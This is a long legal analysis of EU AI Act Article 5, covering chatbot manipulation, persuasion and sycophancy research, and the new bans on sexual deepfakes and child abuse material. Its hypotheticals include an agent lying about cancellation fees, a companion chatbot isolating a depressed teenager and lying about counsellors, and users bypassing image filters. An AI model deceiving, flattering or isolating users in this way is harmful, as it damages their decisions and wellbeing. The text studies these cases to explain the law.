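Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the Union's main law against misleading and aggressive selling, to interpret the term. Under that directive, an authority has to show only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant. It need not prove that the practice changed anyone's decision.

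The Commission carries this over to the AI Act by asking how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches. That works well for an advertisement that everyone sees, but a chatbot writes something different for each user, so there may be no common message to assess. The Commission therefore allows authorities to examine the effect on a specific individual when manipulation is highly personalised.

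The Court of Justice has held that traders can mislead consumers even with correct facts if they present them in a distorting way. A chatbot could raise the same problem if it truthfully lists five advantages of a risky loan and leaves the interest rate until last.

The Commission includes effects on opinions and beliefs. The Future of Privacy Forum considers influence on people's values and opinions a highly subjective criterion that authorities may struggle to apply. Point (a) helps somewhat because it requires a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. If a chatbot changes someone's view of immigration but they never act on it, an authority would have trouble identifying such a decision.

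### What counts as significant harm

The relevant harms are physical, psychological, financial and economic. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. It also considers context and cumulative effects. Injuries, serious damage to health and encouragement to self-harm or commit violent crime meet the threshold of significant harm, but bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't.

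Suppose an energy company trains an agent to handle cancellations and rewards it for every customer who stays. The agent starts telling customers, falsely, that leaving costs €60. This is deception, and it probably changes decisions, but €60 is not a significant loss for most people. The Commission considers scale, but it also says that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in every case, so even a hundred thousand such losses probably do not breach point (a).

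The energy company has most likely still broken consumer law, which does not require significant harm. If the agent learns that customers with heavy debts are easiest to frighten and keeps them on a tariff they cannot afford, point (b) could well apply.

Both bans also protect third parties. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a British man who planned to kill the Queen. A chatbot assured him that he was not mad and that he would succeed. If he had hurt someone, the injury would have been relevant harm even though the victim never used the chatbot.

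The prohibitions are harder to apply to political influence. The Commission recognises that individual harm can be combined with wider damage to society, but its main categories of harm all concern individuals. A chatbot that moves a million voters slightly towards one candidate may greatly affect an election without causing any one voter physical, psychological or financial harm. Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that automated profiling for political campaigns could have a significant effect on citizens under data protection law without causing them significant harm under the AI Act.

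### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission describes persuasion as open influence. The persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but gives relevant and accurate information, explains what the system does and lets people judge for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

The same technology can be used to persuade or to manipulate. A customer service system that analyses callers' emotions with their knowledge, in order to help them, is using persuasion, while an advertising system that secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer a higher price when they are most likely to accept it is manipulating them. Consent can make even subliminal techniques legitimate, as when a language course uses them openly and only with learners who have freely agreed.

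Openness and accuracy are the more useful criteria because an authority can check them. The Commission's criterion that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties is less useful, because much lawful advertising benefits the seller more than the buyer, and the recitals allow common and legitimate advertising. A one-sided benefit should therefore only be a reason to look more closely. Compliance with data protection and consumer law also counts in a company's favour.

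Neither ban covers manipulation without significant harm. The Commission's examples include simulated phishing emails that train staff to recognise fraud, and a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. They also include a companion chatbot whose human-like manner makes users more engaged, provided it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. Other laws may still apply. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, for instance, prohibits online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, whether or not significant harm follows.

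### Does "purposefully" require human intent?

In the phrase "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", "purposefully" could apply to both adjectives or only to "manipulative". The Commission applies it only to "manipulative". It treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, defined by their objective or effect, so a chatbot can use them even if nobody meant it to deceive.

In the Commission's view, a system's techniques can be manipulative even if no human intended them to be, because the system can learn to manipulate during training. The training data may contain many examples of manipulation, which the model learns to reproduce, or the model may learn during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that manipulation earns high scores.

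In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. If raters like answers that flatter them or confirm their views, the adjustment rewards flattery as well as usefulness. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how critics blame this process for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please users rather than tell them uncomfortable truths. The article is a conceptual analysis that explains how manipulation could arise but doesn't measure how often it does. Similarly, a model rewarded for longer conversations could learn to make users feel guilty about leaving, even if no engineer had asked for that.

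A provider can reasonably argue against the Commission's interpretation. The word "purposefully" ought to mean something, and software arguably has no purposes of its own. The Commission's own call to interpret the bans narrowly supports this argument. The word "effect", which the Commission relies on, describes the distortion of behaviour, not the technique. On this view, point (a) would require that somebody chose a manipulative technique, even if they did not intend its consequences.

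The Commission's interpretation seems better. The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) refers to implicit as well as explicit objectives, so "purposefully" can describe the system's objectives rather than a person's state of mind. Lawmakers also deliberately extended the ban to effects. If the ban required a human purpose, a provider could escape it by training a model on a reward that encourages manipulation and not looking at the results. The Court of Justice could still decide that the wording requires a human purpose.

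The exception for incidental manipulation is less convincing because it depends on the provider's precautions, which cannot change the technique a system used. A clearer approach would be to check first whether the system's behaviour shows a stable pattern that serves an identifiable end, such as a sale or a longer conversation, and to consider the provider's precautions when assessing foreseeable harm. Under this approach, one manipulative reply among thousands would be incidental, but a chatbot's habit of pleading with users whenever they say goodbye would not be.

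Academic definitions don't resolve the disagreement. Carroll and colleagues characterise AI manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm (cited in El-Sayed and Brown, 2024). The Commission uses similar ideas but gives them different weight. It requires significant harm, treats covertness as common but unnecessary, and accepts that an objective can be inferred from how the system behaves.

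Krook acknowledges that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent what he sees as the most important kind of manipulation, in which therapeutic chatbots reinforce a person's bad moods over weeks, months or years. Each conversation may seem insignificant, and nobody may have intended the result. He also points to evidence that labelling a chatbot as AI can deepen users' trust in it, which would make the Act's transparency rules less protective. Li and colleagues similarly argue that EU rules deal poorly with output that reinforces biases without being plainly false.

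The Commission answers part of this criticism. It says expressly that the ban covers unintended manipulation, and recognises that psychological harm can build up before anyone notices it. It also says that distortion does not depend on when the harm will appear, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. Proof remains difficult, because an investigator with two years of conversations may find no message that looks unlawful by itself, and will have to show that the pattern changed what the user did. Krook's criticism is therefore stronger as a prediction about enforcement than as a description of what the ban covers.

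### What the persuasion experiments show

The best evidence that chatbots can change minds is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers are from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without knowing which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

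Every group of human persuaders did worse than the AI systems:

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
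| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the restriction changed both length and speed, this does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. However, the number of claims was also more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was.

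These results are legally ambiguous. The researchers had instructed the systems to persuade by providing information, which is close to the Commission's description of lawful persuasion. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. If a commercial chatbot persuaded people with claims they could not recognise as false, an authority could reasonably call that deceptive. A large volume of accurate claims is harder to classify, because it may inform people or leave them unable to work out what matters.

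The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. A chatbot can therefore change what people do with real money. But giving a few pence to a children's charity is far from significant harm, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that larger decisions may work differently.

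The AI systems' effect on attitudes also mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again five to ten months later. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give four and a half months later. Under the Commission's criteria, short-lived effects are less likely to be significant. However, these participants had brief conversations with conversation partners they did not know, whereas someone with a companion chatbot may talk to it every day. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

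Evidence on whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Matz and colleagues, in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found only small effects. The Commission's example of personalised manipulation is therefore plausible, but an authority should not assume that a message is manipulative just because a chatbot has adapted it to the user.

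### What is known about sycophancy and companion chatbots

A sycophantic chatbot influences users differently, by telling them that they are already right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how this affects people's judgement in social situations, such as leaving somebody out of a group. In one regression analysis, sycophantic replies raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.12 points on the rating scale and reduced their willingness to repair the situation by 1.43 points. In another experiment, the increase was smaller, at about 1.0 points, as was the decrease, at about 0.5 points.

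In the first analysis, sycophancy raised participants' trust in the chatbot, their rating of its answers and their intention to return, the last by 0.76 points. This helps explain why training on user ratings could make a model sycophantic. A human-like style did not make sycophancy more effective, and it reduced sycophancy's effect on the intention to return by 0.55 points. This gives little support to the fear that human-like presentation strengthens every form of influence.

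These results show changes in intentions and self-assessment after using a chatbot, but not that anyone lost a friendship or became ill. Sycophancy also does not easily meet the requirement in point (a) that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Chail's chatbot encouraged a plan he already had, so an authority would have to show that he would have abandoned it if the chatbot had answered differently.

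Companion chatbots combine sycophancy with designs that keep people talking. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, includes both among the chatbot designs that can mislead users or weaken their ability to stop. According to 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots*, CDT's researchers examined general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as the companion services Replika and Character.AI, and compiled a list of 37 patterns. The list gives investigators a useful idea of what to look for, but it does not establish how often each pattern occurs or how much harm it does.

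The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that the science is still developing, but the extreme harms some users have experienced justify legislation now. Legislators can act on that basis, but an authority applying Article 5 needs evidence about a particular system. It does not have to wait until that system has hurt someone. Separately, providers of the most capable models must assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

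### A companion chatbot and a distressed teenager

In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to Krook, the chatbot ran on an open-source language model, GPT-J, and had encouraged the man to die and join it in heaven. The man's widow told the newspaper that he would still be alive without those conversations. Her claim that the chatbot caused his death is an allegation made in an interview, not a finding of fact.

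Now suppose a similar chatbot has a 15-year-old user in Belgium. She has been depressed for months and tells the chatbot every night how she feels. When she writes that she might talk to her mother, it replies that her mother would not understand and that only the chatbot really knows her. When she mentions a school counsellor, it falsely says that counsellors always have children like her taken from their families. She tells no one else and later harms herself.

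**The act.** The company that offers the chatbot under its own brand has placed an AI system on the market. The girl uses it privately, so she is not a deployer, and the case concerns the company as provider.

The chatbot's method fits point (b) well. The girl is under 18, and the Commission regards children as particularly prone to form attachments to AI systems. It describes chatbots that foster unhealthy attachment in children by imitating human emotion. If her depression is a long-term impairment, disability is a second ground alongside her age. The chatbot uses her attachment each time it presents itself as the only one who understands. Point (a) may also apply, since the claim about counsellors is deceptive and the appeals to her loyalty look manipulative.

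An investigator would check whether this is a pattern. If the chatbot discourages other young users from seeking help, or does so more strongly when they try to end a conversation, the provider can hardly call it incidental. That claim is much more plausible if it happened once, after hundreds of replies that recommended talking to an adult.

**The distortion.** The distorted behaviour is that the girl did not ask for help. The conversations are unusually good evidence of this distortion, because she proposes speaking to someone, the chatbot objects and she drops the idea. Point (a), unlike point (b), also requires the authority to prove that the chatbot appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The lie about counsellors would be its best evidence of that.

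Self-harm is significant physical harm, and depression that gets worse without treatment can be significant psychological harm. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for children where the risk is uncertain. An authority could therefore act before any child was harmed if it had good evidence that the chatbot was reasonably likely to cause such harm.

The alleged causal link is that the chatbot kept the girl from getting help. The provider will say, correctly, that she was already depressed and that it did not cause her illness, but that does not answer the allegation. The exclusion for unforeseeable outside events is little help to the provider, because the girl had told the chatbot about her distress. Providers of companion chatbots should also expect some of their users to be unhappy teenagers, even if the terms set a minimum age of 18.

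Causation will still be disputed, as it would be with a human who gave the same advice. Krook mentions a British coroner who found that automated recommendations on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to a teenager's death. That finding has no authority under the AI Act, but it shows that an official inquiry can treat an AI system as a contributing cause of death even when the victim was also ill.

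**The provider's precautions.** The provider may have blocked explicit encouragement of self-harm and displayed a helpline number, but those measures don't stop the chatbot from arguing against calling. The provider should also have tested conversations as long as those its users have, because a chatbot that responds well to one alarming message may respond badly after three months of nightly conversations. The provider probably has not breached either ban if its tests and safeguards were adequate and there was only one failure, which it could not have foreseen. If it knew that the chatbot discouraged children from seeking help and left it unchanged because they stayed online longer, it most likely has breached point (b).

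The result is less certain if the girl uses a general-purpose chatbot that its provider sells as a study aid. It was not designed to be a friend, although teenagers foreseeably confide in such systems. For a lonely adult with no disability and no particular social or economic disadvantage, point (b) would not apply, so the authority would have to rely on point (a) and prove both the technique and the impaired decision.

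## How do the bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material reach general image generators?

A company that offers a general image generator breaches points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1) if users can foreseeably and repeatedly generate prohibited sexual material with it and the company has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. An authority does not have to show that the company wanted such material. It also does not have to prove significant harm, which it would have to prove under the bans on manipulation and exploitation. A deployer breaches the bans only if it uses a system to produce such material on purpose.

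### How the bans came about

The Omnibus began as a package to simplify the AI Act, and the Commission's original proposal did not change Article 5. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, several political groups in the European Parliament and several national governments proposed adding bans on child sexual abuse material and intimate deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered depictions that pass for genuine recordings of a real person.

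The best-known case involved Grok, Elon Musk's general chatbot, which a ban on dedicated "undressing" apps would not have covered. According to a Lithuanian news report, tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes*, Grok caused outrage earlier in 2026 by generating nude images of people without their consent. Biometric Update reports that 61 authorities worldwide backed a joint statement about such images, which singled out image and video generation built into widely accessible social media platforms. The Omnibus recitals do not name Grok, but recital 10 gives the "widespread use" of systems that produce this material as a reason for changing Article 5.

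As of April 2026, the addition was planned but not yet law. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They argued that such content overwhelmingly affects women and has a "silencing effect" that limits their participation in democratic life. They also wanted the ban to leave legitimate uses alone and assign liability carefully.

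The text adopted in July addresses both concerns by setting separate tests for providers and deployers (paragraph 1a) and excluding harmless edits (paragraph 1b). The final wording covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so it is also narrower than the AlgorithmWatch brief's phrase "sexualized deepfakes".

### What material the bans cover

| | Point (ba): intimate material | Point (bb): child sexual abuse material |
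|---|---|---|
| Who appears in it | An identifiable real person | A child, including in wholly synthetic material |
| Consent | Explicit consent makes it lawful | Irrelevant |
| Minor edits to existing material | Outside the ban if exposure and sexual activity stay the same | No such exception |
| Other exceptions | Medical use, according to recital 12 | A "without right" defence under national law |

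Recital 12 lists the intimate parts, notably the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini therefore usually falls outside point (ba), even if it humiliates her. The ban also covers audio, which matters for general-purpose systems that generate speech, because a cloned voice in a sexual recording can identify a person as well as a face can. A written sexual story about a real person is probably outside the ban, although the words "or similar material" leave some room for argument.

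**Realism** concerns the person rather than the scene. A sex scene set on Mars is realistic if the face is convincing, and the invented body need not match the person's real one. Recital 12 excludes cartoonish and physically impossible depictions of a body. Taken literally, this would let someone escape the ban by adding a third arm to a photorealistic nude. An authority could reply that the face is still credible and that Article 5 refers only to realistic material, with no mention of impossible bodies.

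Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. Posing nude for a partner, for example, is not consent to an AI-generated video.

A general-purpose system cannot determine from a photograph whether the person in it has consented, and the uploader may be somebody else. The provider's simplest solution is to refuse all such edits, but this also stops people from making intimate pictures of themselves. A provider that wants to offer the function needs a way to check consent, and a box ticked by the uploader is very weak evidence of what the depicted person wants. Under recital 12, systems intended to produce this kind of material should be distributed in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and demonstrated, in compliance with data protection law.

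The medical case is mostly a matter of consent too. Recital 12 mentions mammograms and anatomical simulations among the lawful applications a patient can consent to. If a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency, medical professionals may exceptionally use such a system for diagnosis and treatment, within the limits of medical and fundamental rights law. This exception appears only in the recital, which can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so a hospital has slightly less protection than if lawmakers had put the exception in Article 5. Still, an authority seems very unlikely to fine a hospital for relying on it.

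Paragraph 1b excludes manipulation that does not increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter the nature of the sexual activity. Recital 12 gives the examples of changing the background, adding a heading and improving the contrast. The exclusion cannot rightly be read as permitting face-swapping, one of the oldest kinds of deepfake, although its wording alone seems to, because putting a woman's face on a performer in an existing pornographic video leaves the nudity and the activity as they were. The better view is that the system has *generated* material of the woman, who did not appear in the video before, so the exclusion for minor *manipulation* does not apply. Recital 14 supports this view by describing the ban as covering increases in nudity or explicitness, since the swap creates a sexual depiction of her where there was none.

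Point (bb) takes its definitions from Directive 2011/93/EU, the Union's criminal law on child sexual abuse. The ban can apply even if no real child is identifiable. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of 58 hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, explains that generative tools can produce realistic images of children who do not exist and alter photographs of real ones. This makes victims harder to identify.

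The definitions may soon change, because Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a revised directive in June 2026. The revision also addresses AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. According to INHOPE, it still needs formal adoption, and member states will then have to write it into national law.

### When a provider breaches the bans

A provider breaches the bans by placing a system on the market or putting it into service in either of two situations.

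In the simpler case, the system is intended to generate or manipulate the prohibited material. Safeguards do not make such a system lawful, because its purpose is banned even if it produces the material less often.

The other situation is the relevant test for general-purpose image, video and audio tools, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note on the new rules. The test has three parts.

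**The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.** Article 5(1a) links this outcome to the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities", and any one of these can be enough. For example, a button labelled "remove clothing" is a user-facing functionality, and the ability to redraw a body in a photograph is a capability.

The law does not define "reproducible". It presumably means that someone who repeats the same steps will get prohibited material fairly regularly. It cannot require identical pictures, because most image generators work partly by chance and produce a different picture each time they receive the same request. Material is reproducible in this sense if anyone can get it by copying a prompt from a forum, but not if it appears only once in a year of operation.

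**No significant technical modification is necessary.** Typing a request or uploading a photograph is not a modification, but retraining a model on thousands of nude photographs is surely a significant one.

Small add-on files are a harder case. A user can load one into a downloadable image model in seconds to teach it a new subject, but someone has to train the file first. The modification is trivial for the user but substantial for the file's maker, and Article 5 does not specify whose effort counts. If the user's effort counts, the original provider has to foresee every popular add-on.

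**Reasonable and adequate safeguards are missing.** The safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking reasonably foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A system with good filters may therefore still fail if the provider has no way to act on a victim's complaint.

Under recital 12, preventive measures are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Installing the same filter as competitors is therefore not enough if a provider's own system keeps producing the images. The provider is also responsible for foreseeable workarounds, since the recital covers circumvention that needs no significant technical modification.

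Recital 12 gives examples of measures at each stage:

- Before release, a provider can remove harmful material from the training data (data cleaning) and train the system to decline requests (refusal training).
- While the system runs, it can screen requests, classify finished pictures before the user sees them, and look for accounts that keep trying.
- After a failure, it can act on notices from victims and others.

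The list also includes usage restrictions. William Fry infers from this that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. The firm advises providers to keep a written assessment of whether prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible, evidence that they have tested their safeguards, and a process for acting on reports.

Article 5(1a) requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, while recital 12 also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article prevails if the two conflict, but they need not conflict, because a measure can be reliable without being perfect. A provider should still not take the recital as permission to tolerate a small but regular output of abusive material, particularly of children.

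### How a provider can test its safeguards lawfully

To show that a safeguard works, a provider has to try to make the system misbehave. This testing, called red-teaming, could itself produce child sexual abuse material and expose the testers to prosecution.

Point (bb) therefore does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. This defence, whose name comes from a term in the 2011 directive, covers conduct that would be criminal if the person had no right to carry it out. Recital 13 gives two examples: authorities creating such material to investigate or prosecute crime, and legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban.

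The weakness of this solution is that it depends on national law. The recital describes testing as legitimate, but under the article the exception applies only if the country concerned provides a defence. A laboratory with offices in two member states might have clear protection in one and doubtful protection in the other. It needs local legal advice before it tests anything that could produce an illegal image. Until then, it can check whether the system rejects a request without letting it complete a picture.

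Point (ba) has no equivalent exception for testing, but it hardly needs one. Testers can use pictures of adults who have given explicit consent, or of people who do not exist, so convenience is not a good excuse for using a celebrity's photograph.

### When a deployer breaches the bans

Under Article 5(1a)(b), a deployer breaches the ban only by using the system *for the purpose of* generating or manipulating the prohibited material. This test is the same however good or bad the provider's safeguards are. Recital 12 includes deployers who exploit a system that lacks safeguards, get round a system's safeguards, or misuse a lawful system made for something else.

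An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for a furniture catalogue therefore commits no breach, even though the generator should not have been on the market. The recital also excludes accidental generation, such as when the agency asks for a swimwear picture of a consenting model and the system unexpectedly shows her nude. If the agency produced more pictures after seeing that result, they would not count as accidental.

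Many people who make these images are private individuals. William Fry concludes from the personal-use exemption that their conduct remains largely a matter for national criminal law. The Commission, however, does not consider criminal activity purely personal. Producing child sexual abuse material is a crime throughout the Union, so someone who makes it at home with a chatbot may count as a deployer. Whether someone counts as a deployer for images of adults depends more on the national offence and on whether they shared the images.

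A deployer can face both a criminal prosecution and a penalty under the AI Act for the same images. Recital 15 refers member states to *ne bis in idem*, the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence, which applies when the AI Act penalty is criminal in nature. Under recital 16, the people in the images keep any remedies national law gives them to protect their image, privacy and dignity.

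### The December 2026 draft guidelines

On 2 December 2026, the day the bans began to apply, the European Commission published draft guidelines on them. The Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* describes the draft as explaining how the bans apply and complementing the 2025 Guidelines. Anyone can comment until 8 January 2027, and the Commission may change the text afterwards.

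The draft matters most to providers of general-purpose systems. An undressing app breaches the ban on almost any interpretation, but whether a provider of a general image generator complies depends on terms that the Omnibus leaves undefined, above all "reproducible" and "significant technical modification". The Omnibus also sets no acceptable failure rate and no deadline for fixing a safeguard that has stopped working. Guidance on these points would make it much easier for providers to know what to test and for authorities to treat providers consistently.

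The final version of the Commission's guidelines, like the 2025 Guidelines, will not be binding. William Fry calls the recitals "for now, an important source" on the safeguards test. They will remain important after the Commission adopts its guidelines, because Parliament and the Council adopted the recitals together with the ban.

### Three products under the test

**A dedicated undressing app.** Suppose a small company sells a phone app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, and advertises it with the line "see what she's hiding". The advertising makes the intended purpose plain, so the company breaches point (ba) regardless of its safeguards.

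A more careful company would remove that slogan and tell users to upload only pictures of themselves. Its stated purpose would then be lawful, so it might pass the first test, but it would still have to pass the second. The most obvious misuse is to upload someone else's picture, which works every time without any modification. The company is in breach unless it verifies that the person in the picture is the one who has consented. If the app also accepts photographs of children, the company breaches point (bb) as well.

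The Californian company from the earlier examples hosts a general chatbot that has filters and lets users create and edit pictures. The company does not intend it for sexual purposes, but after the Grok episode it can hardly say that it did not foresee requests to undress people.

The company has trained the system to refuse such requests, checks every picture before the user sees it, and has paid outside testers to attack these safeguards for a month. The testers succeeded a handful of times, never twice with the same method, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. The company probably complies with the bans. The prohibited material is foreseeable but no longer reproducible, and even if an authority considers it still reproducible, the safeguards look adequate.

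Then a user finds a roundabout wording that gets past both checks and posts it on a forum, where hundreds of people copy it. Anyone can now get the same result without any technical modification, on servers the company controls. Recital 12 suggests that the company could track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. It should close the gap and deal with the accounts involved. How fast it must act is unclear, but a company that can block material within hours of a copyright complaint would struggle to justify taking several weeks here.

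This gives an authority a stronger case than the older bans do, because the article itself includes the duty to correct misuse. But the act Article 5 prohibits is still placing the system on the market or putting it into service, and the company had a working correction process when it did so. An authority would have to argue that a process nobody carries out is not a safeguard. A court would probably accept that argument, since correction can happen only after release.

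An open-weight image model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. Article 5 applies only if the developer also supplies something that turns the model into a system, such as a program for requesting pictures. The word "training" in paragraph 1a and the reference to open-source releases in recital 12 show that lawmakers had such products in mind, but not that they meant to remove the distinction between a model and a system.

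*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes what was freely available a few months before the ban. A European watchdog examined image tools on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and applications. Seven of the nine top tools would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a figure that must come from a larger group than those nine. The finding does not show that every tool would now be unlawful, since some may be bare models or have no commercial activity behind them. But a system that undresses people on a plain request clearly meets the first two parts of the test. Without moderation, its provider would have to point to some other safeguard, and the fact that such a simple request worked suggests there was none.

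Filters are a weak safeguard in a system that people run themselves, because a user can often delete them by changing a line of code. It is doubtful whether that counts as a "significant technical modification". A provider of an open-weight system is safer if it builds protection into the model's parameters by cleaning the training data and training the system to refuse. Someone would then have to retrain the model to get the prohibited material, and whoever releases the retrained version as a system becomes its provider.

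Correction after release is harder still, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded to private computers. Recital 12 therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given the provider's method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". The provider could withdraw the faulty version from its own page, publish a better one and warn businesses it knows are using the old one.

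The concession applies only to correction, so providers that give up control of a system still have a duty to prevent the material beforehand. A provider that knows it cannot repair a system later has more reason to test it thoroughly before release. If it cannot make an open release reasonably safe, it can offer the system through its own servers instead.

### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

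Providers can fairly complain that they face the Act's highest fines without being told how good their safeguards have to be. "Reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably" are matters of judgement, so authorities in two countries may assess the same filter differently. A cautious provider may block every nude, including the artistic and medical material that recital 12 expressly leaves lawful. The uncertainty is hardest on small companies, because they cannot afford a long dispute about the state of the art.

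The usual defence of an open list is that a fixed one would soon be out of date. People would find ways around the filters named in 2026, while providers that had installed them all would remain safe from penalties. Recital 12 therefore gives an open list of what measures "could include", and the reference to the state of the art raises the standard as techniques improve. A provider also cannot justify having no moderation by showing that hardly any other image tool has it, because common practice is not the same as the state of the art.

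The flexible standard also helps providers because few general image generators could meet a precise requirement to prevent every prohibited image, though such a requirement would be clearer. Recital 14 justifies the bans as proportionate limits on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, partly because providers of systems not meant for the prohibited material need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures.

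The reply is convincing about measures but doesn't answer the provider's complaint, which is about results. Lawmakers could let companies choose their safeguards and still say how to judge whether these work. A common test might set out how many attempts an evaluator makes, how much skill and time the evaluator has, and how often the system may fail. The test would need updating too, but it could go in guidelines, which are easier to update than a regulation. Until there is such a test, the wording is tolerable in clear cases, such as a tool with no moderation, but a conscientious provider whose filters fail once in every few thousand attacks can't be sure it complies.

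### What the word "capabilities" means for the older bans

None of the eight older bans mentions a system's capabilities. Lawmakers needed to mention them in the new ban because general image generators rarely have a sexual purpose. If the ban had depended on purpose alone, the maker of an undressing app could have avoided it by renaming the app a photo editor, and Grok's provider could have pointed out that it had built a general assistant.

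Recital 12 leaves providers free to develop the capability to produce prohibited images. Banning that capability would have gone much too far, because a system that can paint a nude and edit a holiday photograph has most of what it needs to make a fake nude of a stranger. The word "capabilities" in paragraph 1a therefore only helps to establish that prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible.

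Paragraph 1a narrows the bans in points (ba) and (bb). Those points by themselves cover any system "that generates or manipulates" the material, whatever its provider intended, but under paragraph 1a, placing such a system on the market "is only prohibited where" one of the two provider tests applies. The older bans in points (a) and (b) have the same structure, since they cover a system "that deploys" certain techniques or "exploits" certain vulnerabilities, but no paragraph narrows them in this way. Providers may repeat the argument that lawmakers would have written the same test into the older bans if they had wanted it there, but that argument wrongly assumes that paragraph 1a extends the newer bans. If anything, a provider whose general-purpose chatbot manipulates people has less express protection than one whose image generator makes sexual deepfakes of them.

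An authority might prefer a milder interpretation, in which paragraph 1a only clarifies limits already in Article 5, as recital 11 suggests. Under either interpretation, a provider can be liable for a system that has no prohibited purpose.

This reasoning is weaker for points (d) to (g), which are tied to a specific purpose. The 2026 text is also limited evidence of what the previous lawmakers meant in 2024, so a court would start with the wording of the older ban.

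Paragraph 1a(b) says that use is "only" prohibited where the deployer has the prohibited purpose. If this narrows the ordinary meaning of "use", the older bans may cover some uses the deployer never intended, such as when the insurer's agent analyses employees' voices without being told to. If it merely clarifies that meaning, the insurer can claim the same protection. Nothing in recitals 10 to 16 rules out the second reading.

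## When is scoring people or predicting crime with a general-purpose system banned?

A company or public body breaches point (c) of Article 5(1) if it uses an AI system to judge people by their behaviour or characteristics over time, and those who score badly get worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated part of life. It breaches point (d) if it uses an AI system to predict, from a person's profile or personality alone, that they will commit a crime. Neither ban requires a product made for scoring, so a landlord or a police officer can breach them with an ordinary chatbot and a few sentences of instructions, but it is much harder to hold the chatbot's provider responsible.

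### What point (c) covers

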